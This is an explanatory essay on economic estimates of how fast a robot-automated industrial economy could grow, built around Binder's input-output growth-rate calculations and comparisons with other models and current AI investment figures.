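Making a billion robots a year would require far more steel, gears, electricity and factory buildings, so the industries that supply them would have to grow too. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the first part of his series, Binder uses US government statistics to estimate how fast all these industries could grow together. He calculates a doubling time of 9 to 14 months, assuming 2017 production methods and full reinvestment, and allowing for the cost of robots, harder mining and construction delays.

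### Input-output tables

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry. Aluminium smelters, for example, buy electricity, ore and machining, and aircraft manufacturers buy aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

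The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns the answers into tables, the latest of which cover 2017. Entries are in dollars, but the industries are defined narrowly enough that the figures closely follow physical quantities such as tons of steel. Companion tables list the machines and buildings that each industry owns and how quickly they wear out.

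### The growth rate of a one-product economy

Suppose an economy made a single all-purpose product that served as raw material, machinery and buildings. Three numbers would describe it:

- *a* is the value of materials that go into each dollar of output.
- *k* is the value of machinery and buildings needed to produce a dollar of output per year.
- *d* is the share of that machinery and buildings that wears out each year.

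Out of each dollar of output, *a* goes back in as material and *dk* replaces worn-out capital. If nobody consumes anything, the rest pays for expansion. Growing at a rate *g* takes *gk* of new capital a year, so 1 = *a* + *dk* + *gk*. Solving for *g* gives the von Neumann growth rate:

***g* = (1 − *a* − *dk*) / *k***

For example, if *a* = 0.45, *k* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.08, a factory complex worth $800 million makes $1 billion of product a year. It uses $450 million of that as materials and $64 million to replace worn-out equipment, which leaves $486 million, enough to enlarge the complex by 61% a year. So *g* is 0.61 and output doubles in 1.1 years.

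The same formula can be written as *g* = (1 − *a*)/*k* − *d*. The first term is the value that a dollar of capital adds each year, here about 69 cents, and depreciation subtracts 8 cents. Halving depreciation would raise growth only from 0.61 to 0.65, while halving the capital needed per dollar of output would raise it to 1.3.

### Many industries at once

Real industries need different amounts of each other's products, so the growth rate also depends on their mix. In a hypothetical economy that makes only machines and materials, a dollar of machines takes 40 cents of materials, and a dollar of materials takes 30 cents of other materials. To produce a dollar of output a year, the machine industry needs 50 cents' worth of machines and the materials industry needs a dollar's worth. Machines wear out at 10% a year.

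If *m* is the yearly output of machines and *s* is that of materials, then *s* = 0.4*m* + 0.3*s*, because materials have to supply both industries. This makes *s* equal to 0.57*m*. Machine output has to replace worn-out machines and equip both industries for growth, so *m* = (*g* + 0.1)(0.5*m* + *s*), where *g* is the growth rate. Substituting for *s* gives *g* = 0.83, a doubling every ten months. With any other ratio of materials to machines, one industry would have capacity it couldn't fully use.

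With hundreds of industries, the same reasoning becomes a matrix equation. Let *v* be the list of every industry's output. The matrix *A* holds the materials that each industry needs from every other, *K* the capital and *D* the replacements for worn-out capital, all per dollar of yearly output. If every industry grows at the same rate *g* and nobody consumes anything, then

**(*I* − *A* − *D*) *v* = *g K v***

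where *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1. This is an eigenvalue problem, meaning that only particular values of *g* have a mix *v* that satisfies it. When all the industries depend on one another, a result called the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that only one of those mixes has a positive output for every industry. Its growth rate is the fastest that the whole economy can sustain.

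### Binder's results for the United States

Binder solves this equation for 398 industries. The government's figures for capital and depreciation cover only about 70 broader groups, so each industry gets its group's average, which could hide an industry that needs unusually expensive equipment. He also adds the highways, water systems and public power companies that private industry relies on. These additions raise total capital from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion, which lowers the growth rate.

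Binder first treats labour as free, and gets a rate of 0.61 a year with plants running as they do now. He then adds the cost of replacing workers:

- A $30,000 robot body works around the clock and replaces about four employees who each cost $70,000 a year. Each dollar of yearly wages therefore takes about 10 cents of robot bodies.
- A server with eight AI chips, including its share of the data centre, costs $425,000 and replaces about 130 workers. Each dollar of yearly wages takes about 5 cents of data-centre capital.

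These one-off purchases replace a yearly wage bill, so they lower the growth rate only to 0.56, though ten times the cost would lower it to 0.33. The figure for servers is the less certain of the two because it uses a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith that about 10¹⁵ calculations a second would match a human brain, and the plausible range around that estimate spans a factor of 10,000.

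Longer working hours affect the rate much more than the cost of robots does. Most plants stand idle at night or at weekends, and a plant that produces more from the same equipment needs less capital per dollar of output. The Census Bureau asks manufacturers how much they could make in a national emergency, with no limits on hours but with normal stops for maintenance. At this emergency utilization, the rate with priced labour rises to 0.79. Running every plant for all 168 hours of the week would raise it to 1.26, but machines still need to cool and cutting tools wear out. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between these two rates.

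The table adds his adjustments one at a time. Each cell gives the growth rate per year, with the doubling time in brackets.

| Included in the calculation | Plants run as now | Emergency utilization | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 (14 months) | 0.85 (10 months) | 1.38 (6 months) |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 (15 months) | 0.79 (11 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
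| Mining needs twice the capital | 0.51 (16 months) | 0.70 (12 months) | 1.20 (7 months) |
| Construction lags | 0.45 (18 months) | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.95 (9 months) |
| Some output goes to consumption | 0.23 (36 months) | 0.32 (26 months) | 0.57 (15 months) |

Binder assumes that machines wear out with age, regardless of how much they are used. If wear rose in proportion to output instead, the free-labour rate would fall only modestly, by 2.5 percentage points at emergency utilization and by 9 points with nonstop running.

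To grow at these rates, an economy would need machinery to rise from 1.1% of output to 17.1%, construction from 4.7% to 19.5% and basic metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Robot manufacturing would account for only 1.4%. Moving to that mix would take several years, so the rates in the table apply to a later stage of an industrial explosion, not its start.

To find out whether the United States is unusual, Binder repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. This version uses only 45 broad sectors, which lowers the American rate from 0.61 to 0.54. He sets aside the results for Ireland and the United Kingdom because of problems with their data. Rates for the other 16 countries average 0.54 and range from 0.39 in Germany (a doubling time of 1.8 years) to 0.68 in France (1.0 years).

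That is good evidence that the result doesn't come from a quirk of American statistics. But it can't reveal a flaw in the method, because all the countries' figures go through the same equation. The comparison also leaves out China, which makes more robots than any of these countries, because Binder could not find reliable Chinese data. He expects a somewhat faster rate there because Chinese industry uses more labour and less capital.

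### Construction lags

The formula so far assumes that new capital starts work as soon as industry produces it. In practice, steel and concrete can sit in an unfinished factory for months. In a fast-growing economy, that delay loses a lot of output, because the same materials could have been producing more capital elsewhere.

For a single-product economy, let *r* be the growth rate without delays and *L* the construction lag in years. The capital that enters service today comes from what the economy could produce *L* years ago, when it was smaller. Capital *C* therefore grows according to

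d*C*/d*t* = *r C*(*t* − *L*)

Steady growth at a rate *g* means that the economy was smaller by a factor of *e*^(−*gL*) at that earlier time. Substituting this gives

***g* = *r e*^(−*gL*)**

Because *g* is on both sides of the equation, the easiest way to solve it is to guess a value, calculate the right-hand side and use the result as the next guess. With *r* = 0.61 and a lag of half a year, the answer settles at 0.48, because 0.61 × *e*^(−0.24) is 0.48. The lag raises the doubling time from 1.1 years to 1.4.

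| Construction lag | Growth rate if *r* = 0.61 | Doubling time | Growth rate if *r* = 1.22 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 1.1 years | 1.22 | 0.6 years |
| 3 months | 0.53 | 1.3 years | 0.96 | 0.7 years |
| 6 months | 0.48 | 1.4 years | 0.81 | 0.9 years |
| 1 year | 0.41 | 1.7 years | 0.64 | 1.1 years |
| 2 years | 0.32 | 2.2 years | 0.47 | 1.5 years |

A lag slows growth more when the economy could otherwise grow faster. Doubling the productivity of capital, as in the right-hand half of the table, doubles the growth rate if there is no lag, but raises it by less than half if the lag is two years. Very fast growth would therefore depend on building things quickly as well as on making productive machines.

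Binder uses separate lags for buildings and equipment. The average lag is about half the construction time because builders commit materials gradually, the last of them just before construction ends. His main estimate uses lags of one month for equipment and six months for buildings, which corresponds to about a year of construction. Most factories now take one to two years to build, but he thinks robot crews working day and night might need only three to six months.

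The ramp-up at Tesla's robot plant in Fremont suggests that some factories will need much longer to reach full output. But growth can still be fast despite long delays. With average lags of two years for buildings and six months for equipment, Binder's annual growth rate at emergency utilization falls from 0.79 to 0.46, which is still a doubling every 18 months.

### Metals, oil and electricity

Fast growth would also use up the best mineral deposits. When ore contains half as much metal, a mine must dig and crush about twice as much rock for each tonne of metal, so it needs about twice the equipment.

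Copper is the most serious case among the metals that industry uses in bulk. The average grade of copper ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of machines and buildings would take roughly as much again. Binder estimates that copper mines would then need 1.4 times as much capital per tonne, rising to twice as much for a fivefold expansion and 3.3 times as much for a tenfold one.

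Below a grade of about 0.1%, copper atoms are bound in ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Long before ores became that poor, manufacturers could switch to aluminium for most electrical uses. Aluminium motors would be about 1.3 times as large, which most factories could tolerate. Iron, the metal a machine-building economy needs most, is plentiful at good grades. Altogether, poorer ores reduce Binder's rate of 0.79 by only about 0.02.

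Oil is a much bigger problem. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover about 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that doubling the capital stock would use 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and that a fivefold expansion would use 2,500 to 3,500 billion, more than the recoverable supply. At a growth rate of 0.59 per year, a fivefold expansion would take less than three years. These figures are for a larger copy of the present economy, so they are only a rough guide to what a machine-building economy would need. Gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal would last far longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate.

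An economy that gave up fossil fuels would have to build a lot of expensive generating equipment. Binder calculates the growth rate if the whole grid ran on one technology, assuming emergency utilization and equipment prices projected for 2030.

| Energy source | Growth rate per year before construction lags | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Solar without storage | 0.68 | 12 months |
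| Wind without storage | 0.65 | 13 months |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing five times the capital | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 18 months |

Factories running day and night need steady power, so wind and solar without storage are unrealistic as their only source. Binder accepts that even four hours of batteries wouldn't be enough.

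His main estimate doesn't use these figures. To account for both poorer ores and the switch to clean power, it doubles the capital that mining and oil extraction need, which lowers the rate from 0.79 to 0.70. This allowance is too small if the economy has to run on nuclear power, or on solar power with batteries. Applying lags about as long as Binder's to the rates of 0.45 to 0.50 gives roughly 0.40 to 0.44, or a doubling every 19 to 21 months. Binder's August article also puts the doubling time of an electrified economy closer to two years than one. The estimate of 14 months at emergency utilization therefore better suits an economy that keeps burning fossil fuels.

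### How much people consume

The last row of Binder's results for the United States allows for consumption. It uses the Ramsey model, a standard model of saving, in which the growth rate is

(*r* − *ρ*) / *η*

Here *r* is the maximum rate, *ρ* measures people's impatience, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to them. Estimates of *η* mostly fall between 1 and 2. Binder's figures fit a *ρ* of 0.1 and an *η* of 1.5. Together, these values cut the rate from 0.59 to 0.32 and lengthen the doubling time from 14 months to 26.

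Binder writes elsewhere that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. That fits half of his emergency rate before accounting for depletion and construction lags. Half of the rate after accounting for them, 0.59, would give a doubling time of about 28 months.

He expects competition to push saving up. If two countries start at the same size and could each grow at 0.8 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first will have more than twice the second's output after two years. That gives governments and companies a reason to reinvest heavily, but it doesn't show that they would. The person who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, to an online forum similarly thought that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

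### Production methods for cheap labour

American factories in 2017 used production methods that suited expensive workers and low interest rates. Companies with cheap robots would choose different methods. In Part 3 of his series, Binder estimates how much faster these companies could grow without inventing anything new. His central range is a continuous growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

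He starts by recalculating construction lags industry by industry. He removes all time spent on permits and assumes that robot crews match the fastest building times that anyone has achieved. With 2017 methods at emergency utilization, this gives a rate of 0.68. He then makes four changes:

1. Firms stop paying for things that exist only because people work there, such as offices, payroll departments and driver's cabs.
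2. AI managers bring ordinary plants closer to the best ones. In a typical industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant, and Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of that gap.
3. Manufacturers build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine's thirtieth year of service is worth almost nothing, because total output will have grown a billionfold by then.
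4. Factories use more robot labour and less specialised machinery, since robots and computing would cost only about 8% of a present-day wage.

Binder also looks at older production methods. The von Neumann growth rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947, because companies have spent decades replacing workers with machinery. This made sense when wages were rising, but it increased the capital needed for each ton of steel. With cheap robots, a 1947 mill with 50 workers and little machinery could be a better choice than a 2017 mill with five workers and a lot of machinery. Binder's program picks the cheapest method for each of 97 products from the tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. It doesn't compare methods for the other industries, because they have changed too much or their records are too poor.

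| Methods assumed, at emergency utilization | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods, fastest building times | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without offices and other costs of human staff | 0.88 | 9 months |
| With all four changes | 1.28–1.41 | 6–6.5 months |
| Without human staff costs, plus older methods for the products easiest to compare | 1.12 | 7 months |
| With the first three changes, plus older methods for all 97 products | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 months |

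Removing the costs of human staff is the most secure step, as Binder says, because a factory without people clearly doesn't need offices for them. The estimates for short-lived machines are the weakest. The upper figures in the table depend on how far manufacturers could cut the cost of each type of equipment, and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, supplied those limits from engineering judgement, without measurements. Binder thinks a uniform cut of 10% is probably conservative, but he isn't sure companies could reach Claude's limits.

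The shift from machinery to robot labour is almost as uncertain. Economists have measured how factories respond to small wage changes, and Binder has to extend those results to a wage fall of more than 90%. Older methods have a different weakness. Some of the 97 products, such as electricity and aluminium, are easy to compare in physical units, but others, especially machinery, have to be compared by inflation-adjusted value even though the products have changed since 1987.

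With only the best-supported steps included, the doubling time is 7 to 9 months. That estimate still assumes very fast construction and full reinvestment, and Binder didn't recalculate the effects of resource depletion for the new methods. If half the net output went to consumption, his central range would become roughly 8 to 16 months. Part 3 makes a good case that estimates based on 2017 methods are too slow, but its fastest figures deserve little weight.

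### Whether other estimates support a yearly doubling

In the appendix to their Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how fast the number of robots could double with present-day physical technology. Both methods give a doubling time of about a year.

Davidson and Hadshar's first method compares the value that factories add each year with the value of their buildings and equipment. In 2022, American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion using $5.4 trillion of capital. (Their note gives both figures in billions, evidently by mistake, but the ratio is the same.) They conclude that manufacturing capital could reproduce itself in about two years. They think AI management could shorten that time by a factor of two to four, so they reduce their estimate to a year or less.

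This is the one-product formula without depreciation or compounding. Dividing 2.6 by 5.4 gives a growth rate of 0.48 a year, which doubles capital in 17 months once new factories help build others. Subtracting 8% for depreciation lengthens that to 21 months. The two omissions partly cancel out, so the first estimate of two years is reasonable. But Davidson and Hadshar need large gains from better management to reach one year, while Binder reaches it without any.

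Davidson and Hadshar's second method, to which they give less weight, starts from what a robot could earn. A $100,000 humanoid working day and night, twice as productively as an average labourer, would do $240,000 of work a year and pay for itself in five months. Adding the cost of building new factories quickly brings the doubling time to one or two years. They then reduce this to a year or less because AI would take over the office work involved in making robots. They also end with a looser estimate than "about one year", putting the first doublings at "a few years, rather than months or decades".

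Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up after that, because in many industries costs fall by a predictable amount each time production doubles. They estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. Cheaper robots alone couldn't double the growth rate in Binder's model. Even free labour raises it only from 0.56 to 0.61, because most of the capital is in buildings and other machinery. Buildings and machinery would have to get cheaper at a similar pace. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that a type of capital whose cost fell more slowly could hold back growth.

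Economists have reached similar conclusions from more abstract models. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, consider an economy where machines can do all the work. If each machine can build *A* machines a year, a share *s* of output goes into new machines and a fraction *d* wears out, then the number of machines grows at

*sA* − *d*

If everything is reinvested, this is Binder's one-product formula, where *A* is the value that a dollar of capital adds in a year. Trammell and Korinek's model takes *A* as given. Their conclusion that growth would be rapid requires *A* to be fairly high, and Binder's tables measure *A*.

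They also consider what happens if production needs land or other resources that nobody can copy. If these account for 5% of output, the long-run growth rate is 20 times the yearly improvement in technology, compared with about 1.5 times today. If technology improved by 1% a year, the economy would then grow by 20% a year, doubling every three and a half years. Before reaching that rate, the economy could grow much faster by copying machines, because a tenfold increase in machines would reduce the output of each one by only about 11%.

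Hanson's model has the same structure but gives a much larger share of output to things that can't be copied. In its 2001 example, machines, buildings and machine workers together account for 77% of output, which leaves 23% for everything else. A tenfold increase in machines would reduce each one's output by about 41%. This slowdown is why Hanson's result depends heavily on falling computer prices. Trammell and Korinek think the natural-resource share is below 5%. If so, the slowdown in Hanson's model starts much too early.

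The three works that Binder cites as consistent with his result are not all independent of his work or of each other. Davidson and Hadshar credit their first method to Binder and his colleague Constantin Arnscheidt, and its data comes from the same agency as Binder's. Davidson also commented on drafts of Binder's work. Trammell and Korinek took parts of their model from Hanson. Hanson's estimate is independent of Binder's but depends on those falling computer prices. The best outside check is still the OECD data, which comes from other countries' statistics, although Binder did the calculation.

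### The objection from computer chips

A reader commenting on Part 1 suggested that computer chips might be the main obstacle to doubling all physical capital every year, because the most advanced chip factories are extremely complicated and their equipment takes a long time to make. The reader still thought a fairly fast industrial explosion was likely, but wanted someone to analyse chips separately.

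Binder, replying as djbinder, says Part 1 addresses only how fast industry could grow once it had the best mix of equipment, not how fast it could grow from the equipment that exists now. In the best mix, chip production is a small share of total capital, so the economy could make up for slow construction by starting more chip factories earlier.

Under the lag formula, an economy growing at 0.59 a year would need to commit about 3.3 times as much equipment to chip factories if they took two years to start producing as it would if they opened at once. Data centres account for only about 0.5% of output in Binder's fast-growing economy, so it could afford to more than triple the investment in their chips.

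The reader answered that money might not be enough to expand such a complex industry so quickly, and that chips might limit the fourth doubling even if they didn't limit the first. Binder's tables can't settle this because they show what a chip factory costs but include no limit on how quickly its suppliers can learn to make more lithography machines, the tools that print circuits on chips. Binder also concedes that one of his broader sectors could hide a bottleneck.

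A shortage of skilled workers could also limit growth. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt conclude in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that this shortage makes chip factories unlikely to supply more than 10³⁶ calculations' worth of AI computing in total by 2034, though they still think a large expansion is plausible. AGI would presumably ease the shortage, but trained engineers might be hard to replace at first. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* argues that chip output would grow slowly even if AI did all digital office work at ten times human speed. That scenario doesn't include robots that can build factories and equipment, so it is more relevant to the first years after AGI than to a fully automated economy.

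The seriousness of the chip problem depends largely on how much computing an AI worker needs. At Binder's central estimate, replacing a dollar of yearly wages takes 5 cents of data-centre capital. If AI needed 1,000 times as much computing, the figure would be $50, and chips would dominate investment across the economy. Binder agrees that this would slow growth considerably, but expects the slowdown to be brief because the cost of running AI at a given level of ability keeps falling.

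## How much capital the build-out needs and who would supply it

Someone has to pay for the first robots and automated factories before income from those can fund more. In Binder's simple model of this seed investment, total output would double in about five years if investors put 13% of American GDP a year into automated industry, and would still double in about twelve years if they put in 0.1%, less than a hundredth as much.

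### The seed-investment model

In Binder's model, investors divert a fixed share of today's output each year into a new automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. The model uses four quantities:

- *Y* is today's yearly output, which stays constant.
- *f* is the share of it that investors put into the automated sector.
- *g* is the von Neumann growth rate, at which the sector can copy itself.
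- *k* is the capital needed to produce a dollar of GDP per year.

The sector's capital, *K*, grows through reinvestment and through the money from outside:

d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *fY*

If the sector starts with nothing, its capital after *t* years is

*K*(*t*) = (*fY*/*g*)(*e*^(*gt*) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the automated sector produces as much as today's whole economy, which takes capital worth *kY*. Setting *K* equal to *kY* and solving for the time gives

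***T* = (1/*g*) ln(1 + *gk*/*f*)**

*The AI Industrial Explosion* gives growth rates of 0.56 to 0.79 a year after including the cost of robots and computing, but before allowing for depletion and construction lags. With *g* at 0.6 and *k* at 3, the formula gives 4.5 years for a share of 13% and 12.5 years for 0.1%, close to Binder's rounded results. The table assumes a US GDP of $32 trillion.

| Share of GDP invested | Dollars per year | Years to double output if *g* = 0.3 | If *g* = 0.6 | If *g* = 1.0 |
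|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | $4.2 trillion | 6.9 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 2.6% | $830 billion | 11.9 | 7.1 | 4.8 |
| 1% | $320 billion | 15.0 | 8.7 | 5.7 |
| 0.1% | $32 billion | 22.7 | 12.5 | 8.0 |

Halving the investment causes a delay of less than one doubling time. If *x* is *gk*/*f*, halving *f* changes the logarithm from ln(1 + *x*) to ln(1 + 2*x*), an increase of less than ln 2. The delay is therefore less than 0.693/*g*, which is 14 months when *g* is 0.6. Cutting investment from 13% to 0.1% takes about seven halvings and adds eight years.

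The automated sector would supply most of its own capital. By the time it matched today's economy, it would own about $96 trillion of machines and buildings. Outside investors would have contributed about $19 trillion of that if they invested 13% of GDP, and only about $400 billion if they invested 0.1%. But the owners would have to reinvest all their profits for years. If they reinvested half, *g* would fall to 0.3, and output would take almost seven years to double even with an investment of 13% of GDP.

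The value of *k* is probably too high, because it counts all the capital in today's economy, including houses, which factories don't need. A sector that grows by 0.6 a year through reinvestment must produce 60 cents of net output a year for each dollar of capital. It would match today's output with capital worth about 1.7 times GDP, not three times. Using that figure brings every date in the *g* = 0.6 column forward by about a year.

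Other simplifications make the model too optimistic, especially when investment is small. In the formula, $1 million of automated industry can grow at the same rate as $1 trillion, but real plants have minimum sizes. A single advanced chip factory can cost $20 billion, most of a year's investment at 0.1% of GDP. A small automated sector would have to keep buying chips, steel and machine tools from ordinary companies, and the number of human workers would still limit how fast those companies could grow.

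At the other end of the range, money can't immediately buy goods that nobody has the capacity to make. Doubling the budget for robots wouldn't double the supply of precision gearboxes until their makers had more machine tools. Binder takes 13% as a rough upper limit on *f* because that is the share of GDP that now goes into structures, equipment and housing. The rest of the economy makes consumer goods and services, which would be of little use to an automated sector.

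Binder also expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, making physical goods more expensive at first. Higher prices would bring idle factories back into use, and more people might take factory jobs while the boom lasted. If equipment cost twice as much, the same seed money would buy half as much, which would mean a delay of under 14 months according to the formula. A shortage that higher prices couldn't relieve would be worse, because it would also constrain the automated sector and lower *g* itself.

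### How soon a robot would pay for itself

Investors would have a strong reason to supply the money if robots were as profitable as Binder expects. In his example, a $30,000 robot works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour. It does $5,040 worth of work a week and pays for itself in about six weeks. The $30,000 price is plausible for a mass-produced robot, since Tesla is reportedly aiming for a price of $20,000 for its full-size Optimus.

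The six-week figure leaves out almost everything that makes industrial equipment expensive to use. The table below adds some of these costs one at a time. All figures after the first row are invented.

| Assumption added | Value of work per week, after running costs | Initial cost | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder's example | $5,040 | $30,000 | 6 weeks |
| Robot works 70% of the time | $3,528 | $30,000 | 9 weeks |
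| It works at half of human speed | $1,764 | $30,000 | 17 weeks |
| Fitting it into the factory costs $60,000 | $1,764 | $90,000 | 1 year |
| Repairs, power and computing cost $300 a week | $1,464 | $90,000 | 1.2 years |
| The value of its work falls by half | $582 | $90,000 | 3 years |

A payback time of a year or so would still be excellent for factory equipment. The last row is less attractive, particularly if the robot wears out after two years, as early humanoids might. It is also the most likely case if an industrial explosion succeeds. The first robots would compete with people who earn $30 an hour, but later ones would compete with other robots, and the price of their work would fall towards the cost of providing it. Customers would then get most of the benefit. Investors who expect this have a reason to invest early, but also to avoid factories that take several years to build.

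High interest rates would have little effect on projects that pay back quickly and a large effect on slower ones. At 30% a year, Binder's robot would take less than a day longer to pay for itself, while the robot in the last row would take more than seven years instead of three. Rates might well rise that high, because nobody would lend at 5% when automated factories could grow by 60% a year. High rates wouldn't stop the build-out, since they would result from robots being so profitable. But they would shift investment from power stations, which an expanding industry also needs, to equipment that pays back sooner.

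### Past mobilisations and present spending

Countries can redirect a large share of their output in wartime. American defence spending rose from less than 2% of GDP in 1940 to more than a third in 1943, well above Binder's 13%, though much of it paid for soldiers, food and fuel. The money came from taxes, war bonds and central-bank support, and the government itself paid for many of the new arms factories. Private investors have never put close to a third of GDP into a single new industry.

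Railways are a better guide to a private boom. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* puts American railway investment at 0.2% of GDP in 1830, 0.9% in 1839 and 2.6% at its peak in 1854. It compares this with AI-related investment in the first half of 2025, which raised GDP at an annual rate of 1.3%. But the railway figures are total spending as a share of GDP, while the AI figure is what investment added to GDP growth.

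Spending on AI data centres has now reached the same share of GDP as spending on the railways did. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that five technology companies plan to spend up to $828 billion in 2026. Amazon plans about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The five-company total is about 2.6% of American GDP, although the companies will spend some of it abroad. Expectations have risen since July, when *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) gave a forecast of $745 billion for the year.

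Commitments for later years are larger but harder to interpret. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet's share is over $1 trillion, nearly eight times what it was a year earlier. About $1.3 trillion of the total is for future leases, some of which last 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders. Some of the commitments, such as Amazon's content deals, have nothing to do with data centres. The $3 trillion is not a yearly rate, so it can't be used as *f* in the seed model.

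Far less capital goes to robots. At an assumed $50,000 each, the roughly 600,000 industrial robots that factories installed in 2025 would have cost $30 billion. At an assumed $100,000 each, which is high compared with what Chinese makers charge, the 16,000 humanoids made that year would have cost $1.6 billion, and the roughly 54,000 expected in 2026 would cost $5.4 billion.

Together, these purchases come to roughly 0.1% of American GDP, the lowest share in the seed model. But they aren't yet seed investment in Binder's sense, because the robots mostly work in factories that still depend on people. Data centres would supply computing for an automated workforce, and the power plants built for them would be useful, but they aren't a close substitute for seed investment because they don't produce machine tools or steel.

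If investors moved as much money into automated industry as the five companies are spending in 2026, output in the model would first double after about seven years. The $500 billion robot-manufacturing project that Metaculus forecasters consider likely before 2031 would be much smaller, at about 0.3% of GDP a year if spread over five years. If investment continued at that rate, output would double 10 to 11 years after robots became able to do the work.

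### Why GATE calls for far more investment

Some economic models imply that even the present boom in AI investment is much too small. Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, *GATE* (2025), simulates how much the world should invest in AI if AI will eventually automate all work. It initially allocates about 20% of world output to AI. A later article, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), puts the optimal investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. That is about 30 times what the five technology companies plan to spend in 2026.

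The model works as a loop:

1. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital and AI. The AI money pays for chips and for research into better hardware and software.
2. More computing power and better software let AI do a larger share of all tasks, and allow more AI workers to do each one.
3. The AI workers, together with people and ordinary capital, produce more output.
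4. The planner divides the larger output in the same way.

The planner chooses the whole path in advance to maximize a typical household's satisfaction from consumption over time. Consumption counts for more the sooner it comes, so the planner will give up a lot of it now if the investment brings a large enough increase soon.

Potlogea and Ho explain the $25 trillion by noting that AI could take over much of the work for which people worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. Ignoring running costs and discounting, an extra $25 trillion would be worth spending if it brought $50 trillion a year of AI work forward by six months. In the model, spending this money long before AI earns anything makes sense because the planner knows that full automation will come.

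GATE does make rapid expansion expensive. The model's technical paper, *GATE* (2025), gives the cost of adding an amount *I* to an existing capital stock *K* in a year as

*I* + *aI*²/(2*K*)

where *a* is roughly the number of years in which the stock could double without serious extra costs. If *a* is one year, adding 10% to the stock costs 10.5% of its value, while doubling it costs 150%. In its online documentation, Epoch AI says that spending as much as the whole stock is worth in one year would waste around 70% of the money. The formula gives a loss of only 27%, so the documentation seems to have confused what is lost with what remains. Computer chips have a separate and steeper cost curve.

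Real investors differ from the planner in two ways that GATE can partly represent. They don't receive all the benefits of their research, because competitors copy it and customers pay lower prices. They also don't know whether full automation is possible. Potlogea and Ho found that a large adjustment for the first difference barely changed investment in 2025. When they added a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks, investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%.

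In this version, progress looks the same in the optimistic and pessimistic cases until AI has automated 30% of tasks, so the planner can't tell from early success which case is true. Robots that fold laundry or move boxes might leave investors similarly unsure whether robots could ever build a factory.

Even 15% of world output is about 20 times the 2026 spending plans. Potlogea and Ho don't know what explains the difference. They suggest investors may fear regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits, follow what others do, or know something the model leaves out. They take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they think the model's forecast of 23% growth in 2027 is extremely unlikely to be right.

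GATE leaves out robots, which is its most important omission for forecasts of robot-driven growth. Epoch AI acknowledges that in the model AI software can replace human workers at every task, though in practice it would often need equipment. Investment in the model goes to chips and data centres, so its figures can't be used to estimate how much capital an automated industry would need. They do support the narrower claim that investors confident of full automation could reasonably spend enormous sums before seeing any revenue.

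### What could hold capital back

Doubt about AI could delay growth more than a small budget would. In the seed model, waiting two years to invest delays the first doubling by two years, while cutting investment by two-thirds from the start delays it by less. A modest early programme would therefore be worth more than a huge one that began only after everyone agreed that robots worked.

Financing is already becoming harder for the companies best able to pay. Stanciuc reports that AI spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more on operations and investment than they take in. Oracle was the first of the five to do so and doesn't expect positive free cash flow until 2028. The research firm Gartner has warned that much of the spending may never pay off. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, fears about the spending helped wipe $1 trillion from the value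 of companies in the Nasdaq 100.

Investing 13% of American GDP would take five times as much money every year. Technology companies couldn't pay for that from their profits, so lenders, pension funds, foreign investors or governments would have to invest too. They would do so if robots paid for themselves within a year, but might not if it took three years, at least without government support of the kind that arms manufacturers received in the Second World War.

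A financial crash wouldn't necessarily end the build-out. The economist Ricardo Caballero has modelled an AI boom in which optimism keeps share prices high, which helps fund investment. In his model, the transition to high investment fails if investors revise their beliefs down before companies have installed enough capital. After that point, the transition continues even though shareholders lose money. Automated factories, like railways, would still work after their owners went bankrupt. But a crash in the next few years would come before such factories existed, and it could make investors more reluctant to fund them.

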